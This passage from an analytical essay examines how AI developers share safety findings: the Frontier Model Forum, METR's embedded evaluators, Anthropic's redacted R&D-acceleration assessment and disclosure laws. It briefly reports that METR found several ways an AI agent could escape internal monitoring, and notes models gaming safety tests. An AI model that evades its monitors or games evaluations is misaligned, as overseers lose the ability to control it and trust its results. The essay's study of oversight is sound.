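| Dangerous capabilities | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or an ability to act without human control |

Forum members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company that learns of a new jailbreak may generate training data to teach its own model to resist it, or add the jailbreak to its tests. The forum says it has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

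The agreement covers dangers much more clearly than remedies. A training technique that makes a model more honest does not clearly fall into any of the three categories, so a firm could comply fully without sharing its best safety methods.

The forum says its first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but gives no examples or numbers. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often firms contribute, whether some take much more than they give, or what happens to a firm that breaks the rules. Aviation's shared database, ASIAS, is also closed to the public, but after the Washington collision government investigators examined what it had missed and published their findings. The forum's brief mentions no outside review of its own exchange.

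The six members also do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The forum wants to admit more companies and explore sharing with governments. A larger group could spread warnings further, but members might share less because they would be trusting more competitors with each disclosure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can examine what a firm will not publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

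In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, which would support the idea that one firm's openness leads others to share more. But Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, so government pressure may explain some of the change.

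Other developers can use the evaluators' reports to check their own systems for gaps found at another company. METR has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their own companies. In OpenAI's case, METR reported several ways an agent could escape monitoring. It also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

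METR (2026) wrote in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed. Because this criticism is public, another company planning such a survey could learn from those mistakes.

Anthropic had more control over some of METR's earlier work than it has under the new arrangement. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing.

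METR now works inside two direct competitors. Its staff may notice that one has solved a safety problem that the other still has. Confidentiality would presumably stop them from passing on the solution, but they could encourage the first company to publish it. METR could then serve as a go-between, like the universities through which some self-driving-car employees preferred to share information, rather than giving it directly to rivals.

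### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This mattered for safety because if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow faster than people can test and control them. It also mattered for competition because a competitor would like to know how Anthropic had used AI to speed up its research.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had interviewed staff and seen data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

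The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz says the redactions included an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing.

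Redactions in METR's earlier reports had mattered less. Sato, who works at METR, said that its GPT-5 report left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", but that this did not affect the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it disclosed. Anthropic seems to have redacted more in November because METR had seen more. An evaluator with deeper access will find better evidence, and that evidence is more likely to be useful to competitors.

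The redactions clearly protect Anthropic's lead. They may also protect the public, since a rival that learned how to speed up its research could build dangerous models sooner. Hoarding is therefore very hard to identify from the outside, because a firm that wanted only to keep its advantage could give the same reason as one trying to prevent a race.

The arrangement still gave the public information that Anthropic had left out. In its public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed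 that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside researchers can weigh a conclusion properly only if they can see the evidence. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it is too early to rely on auditors to confirm that a firm has met a standard. Researchers first have to agree on what good evidence would look like, and they cannot do that if only a few people have seen the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the alternative was no report, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

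### What the law makes firms disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

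The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office is supposed to publish a yearly summary without company names. Developers could use it to learn which kinds of incidents are common, much as airlines use the totals in ASIAS, but it would be far too slow for urgent warnings.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

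These laws make it harder for a firm to stay silent about its policies or its worst failures, but they don't require it to give competitors a method for preventing those failures. A firm may also worry that voluntarily telling competitors about an incident will oblige it to tell the regulator, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that firms would then share less. The Forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but aviation's experience with pilots who feared punishment supports their warning.

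### Is an AI safety method like a seat belt?

Volvo could share its three-point belt design without sharing the rest of the car's design. Some AI safety work is similar. A developer can share a prompt for scoring written reasoning, or a description of a jailbreak, while revealing almost nothing about how it builds its models. The recipient can use either with a completely different model.

Other safety methods have turned out to provide most of a product's appeal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also turned models that merely continued text into helpful chatbots, which helped make AI companies profitable. A firm that published an equally effective method today would help its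 rivals make their products better as well as safer.

Scalable oversight raises the same problem. This is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for them to check unaided, for example by having another model look for errors. A better way to find errors also provides a better training signal, so it could make models more capable. The firm therefore cannot easily publish only the part that concerns safety.

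| Safety work | Can a firm hand it over alone? | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for scoring written reasoning | Yes | Very little |
| Description of a jailbreak | Yes | Help for attackers until developers fix it |
| Training material on ethical dilemmas | Partly | How the firm shapes its model's character |
| Better training from human feedback | No | A more useful product |
| Evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating | Often not | Research methods, computing power and plans |

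AI safeguards are also harder to inspect than a seat belt. Customers can see how a company's model responds but not how it was trained. A developer that copies another's published training method without knowing about the failed experiments behind it could miss what matters most about the method, as the makers of Y-shaped belts did.

Unlike a seat belt design, a safety test can also become less useful once it is published. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has made its model safer or has taught it to do well on particular tests. Some carmakers raised the same doubt when they strengthened only the side of the car that the IIHS tested. A firm may therefore have a good reason to keep some test questions private while publishing the method behind them.

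### Applying the sharing rule

Under the rule from the discussion of antitrust, a firm gains by sharing when *R* + *d*(*c* − *g*) > *L*. *R* is the credit the firm gets for sharing, *d* is how much sharing lowers a rival's risk of an accident, and *L* is the value of the lead the firm gives up. *R* can be negative if sharing brings bad publicity.

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. As in the earlier example, the spillover loss (*c*) is 400, and the gain from switching (*g*) is 100 in the fifth column and 450 in the last, where competition on safety is stronger.

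| What the firm could share | *R* | *d* | *L* | *R* + *d*(*c* − *g*), weak competition | *R* + *d*(*c* − *g*), strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, in public | −20 | 0.05 | 1 | −5 | −22.5 |
| Incident report, in private | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 15 | −2.5 |
| Test method, in public | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Training technique, in public | 5 | 0.05 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |

When competition is weak, the firm publishes the test method and shares the incident report privately. It withholds the training technique because sharing it would gain the firm 20 and lose it 50. Sharing the technique would benefit the firm only if the technique cut the rival's risk by more than 15 percentage points.

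When competition on safety is strong, the firm would profit from its rival's accident, so it doesn't share the private incident report. It still publishes the test method, because the credit alone is worth more than the small lead it gives up. A researcher who counted only publications would miss that the rival no longer receives the most useful warning.

In reality, *R* would probably also rise with competition. That would encourage firms to publish test methods and perhaps some training techniques. It would do little to encourage them to share reports privately, because private sharing earns no public credit.

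If an AI system helped to cause mass deaths, governments might restrict every frontier developer, and a firm would hardly make up for that by winning customers from a rival. *c* would then be far larger than *g*, even among fierce competitors. This may be why the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about weapons and cyberattacks, while the agreement doesn't require them to share methods for making chatbots more reliable. But the threat of a catastrophe gives a firm reason to share only if it believes its warning would noticeably reduce the danger.

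Anthropic published its 2026 training results even though the rule suggests that firms will often withhold training techniques. Anthropic may have expected to lose only a small lead, or to gain a lot of credit with researchers. It may also care about safety for reasons other than profit, which the rule doesn't account for.

### What would settle the question

No study appears to have measured whether competition on safety makes AI firms share more or less overall. Counting papers would not be enough. If a firm finishes 50 safety projects one year and publishes 40, then finishes 120 the next year and publishes 60, it has published 50% more papers, but the proportion of its work that it publishes has fallen from 80% to 50%.

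A better study would start from a list of finished projects at several firms. For each project, researchers would need to know when the firm finished it, whether and when the firm published the result or shared it privately, and why it held anything back. They could then see whether firms withheld more when a result had commercial value, after allowing for the effort of writing it up and the risk of helping attackers.

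To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would also need an event that made safety matter more to some firms' customers than to others'. A large contract that suddenly required proof of safety could work, if only some of the firms were bidding for it. The researchers would compare how much each group shared before and after, as Bachmann and colleagues did with sales of German cars. They would also have to find out whether rivals adopted what was shared, since a paper doesn't make other developers' models safer unless they use it.

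Only people with access to the firms' internal records could compile such a list. If the firms let them, METR and the other evaluators could count the projects and publish the totals without describing the research.
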